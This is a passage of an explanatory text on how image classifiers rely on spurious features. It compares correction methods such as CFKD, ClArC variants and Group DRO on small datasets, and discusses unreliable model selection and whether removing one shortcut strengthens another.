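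Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared IRM and other methods for handling new sources in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), and found that carefully tuned ordinary ERM was competitive with them. They also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. On Colored MNIST, the colour rule gets 85% accuracy on validation images from the training environments and the shape rule gets at most 75%, so a developer who relies on those scores will pick settings that make IRM fail.

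Their result is a serious objection to claims that these methods work in general. It is consistent with the large gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, where researchers know the spurious feature and measure performance on the group it harms. Data from a new source can differ in many ways at once, and correcting for one difference may do little for average performance.

### A comparison with very few exceptions

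Waterbirds and CelebA have at least 56 training images in every group. In 2026, Delzer and Bender compared five remedies with far less to work with. In most of their tests, each minority group had eight training images and two validation images, out of 1,000 in total. The tasks and spurious features were:

- Squares: the brightness of a small square, with the brightness of the background
- Smiling: whether a face is smiling, with the darkness of a watermark
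- Blond: hair colour, with the person's sex
- Camelyon17: cancer in tissue samples, with a colour cast that depends on the hospital
- Follicles: the maturity of ovarian follicles, with their size

In the "two-sided" versions of the first four datasets, the spurious feature agreed with the label for 98% of the images in each class. In the "one-sided" versions, the feature was evenly split in one class, leaving only one minority group. The Follicles dataset kept its natural proportions and had more exceptions to the pattern.

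Besides Group DRO, last-layer retraining and CFKD, the researchers tested two methods that look for the spurious feature inside the network. Both compare the internal representations of images with and without the feature and calculate a direction $v$ that separates them. P-ClArC removes that direction from each representation $a$:

$$a' = a - v\,v^{\top}(a - z),$$

where $z$ is the average representation of images without the feature. RR-ClArC instead adds a penalty to the loss when the output is sensitive to changes along $v$. The table gives the average of the four group accuracies, with true group labels for every method that needs them.

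| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, two-sided | 51.1 | **94.5** | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, one-sided | 68.1 | 91.5 | **92.4** | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, two-sided | 51.3 | **79.6** | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
| Smiling, one-sided | 59.4 | **86.6** | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, two-sided | 72.7 | **79.1** | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
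| Blond, one-sided | 76.2 | **87.2** | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, two-sided | 55.3 | 78.7 | **81.3** | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, one-sided | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | **81.8** |
| Follicles | 72.5 | **83.9** | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| Mean | 64.7 | 84.1 | 78.9 | 75.2 | 71.3 | 68.8 |

CFKD came first in six of the nine cases and RR-ClArC in two. By worst-group accuracy, CFKD came first in only four cases and RR-ClArC in three. On one-sided Camelyon17, CFKD lowered worst-group accuracy from 42.1% to 36.2%.

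Bender also helped develop CFKD, and the design gave it an important advantage. Its teacher was a network trained on a version of the data with equal groups, so CFKD had information that the other methods lacked. Delzer and Bender argue that a human expert would have such knowledge in practice, which is reasonable for smiles but less certain for tumours.

The older methods were at a disadvantage. Last-layer retraining had no unseen images to train on. Group DRO normally trains a network from the start, but here it was applied to one that had already fitted most of its images. Group DRO's poor results therefore don't conflict much with its success on larger datasets. They are another sign that a remedy has little effect once a network has memorised the exceptions.

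Model selection is unreliable when a minority group has two validation images, because the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A classifier that is right half the time on that group has a 1 in 4 chance of getting both images right. With two such groups, it has a 1 in 16 chance of getting all four right, so a search through 50 settings that each produce such a classifier would find about three with perfect scores by luck if their errors were independent.

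Delzer and Bender found that, for P-ClArC on one-sided Blond, validation accuracy was highest when they removed the direction after the first layer, but test accuracy was highest when they removed it after the sixth. On Follicles, P-ClArC did better with partly wrong group labels (78.3%) than with the true ones (76.6%), apparently because the search happened to find a better setting.

The researchers also tried to obtain realistic group labels by grouping heatmaps, the method that had revealed the horse watermarks, but for four of the nine cases they found no labels good enough to use. In the worst case they did use, only 20% of the images assigned to a minority group belonged there. With such labels on Follicles, RR-ClArC ended at 68.8%, below the uncorrected network.

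### Whether one shortcut replaces another

Most of these tests involve a single known spurious feature, but ordinary pictures contain many. In *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), Zhiheng Li and others reported that reducing reliance on one shortcut often increases reliance on another. They used UrbanCars, a dataset in which both the background and an object beside the car are correlated with the label. They also used a watermark that networks trained on ImageNet associate with cardboard boxes.

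Gradient starvation could explain this. Suppose two shortcuts each add 2.3 to the score for the correct label. The network then gives that label a probability $P$ of 99%, and the factor $1-P$ that scales its gradient is 0.01. Without the first shortcut, $P$ drops to 91% and the factor rises to 0.09. The gradient from each image is now about nine times as large for the remaining features, so training strengthens the network's reliance on the second shortcut as well as on the object.

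Delzer and Bender found extra spurious patterns by accident. In one of their small Camelyon17 subsets, black bars covered part of some images, all of which showed healthy tissue. In Blond, the heatmaps often grouped by background colour instead of by sex. A method that removed only the intended spurious feature would have left the classifier able to use these patterns.

Stojnić and colleagues found the opposite effect with traces left by cameras and file processing. Reducing a network's sensitivity to one kind of trace also reduced its sensitivity to others, just as strengthening the link between compression and class had made networks more sensitive to resizing and camera make.

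The two findings are compatible because the shortcuts differ. A background and a nearby object occupy different parts of a picture, and a network can use either without the other. Removing the background leaves the features for the object beside the car intact and can make the network rely on them more. Compression, resizing and the make of camera all leave traces in fine pixel detail, so a network probably detects them with some of the same internal features, and weakening those features affects all the traces.
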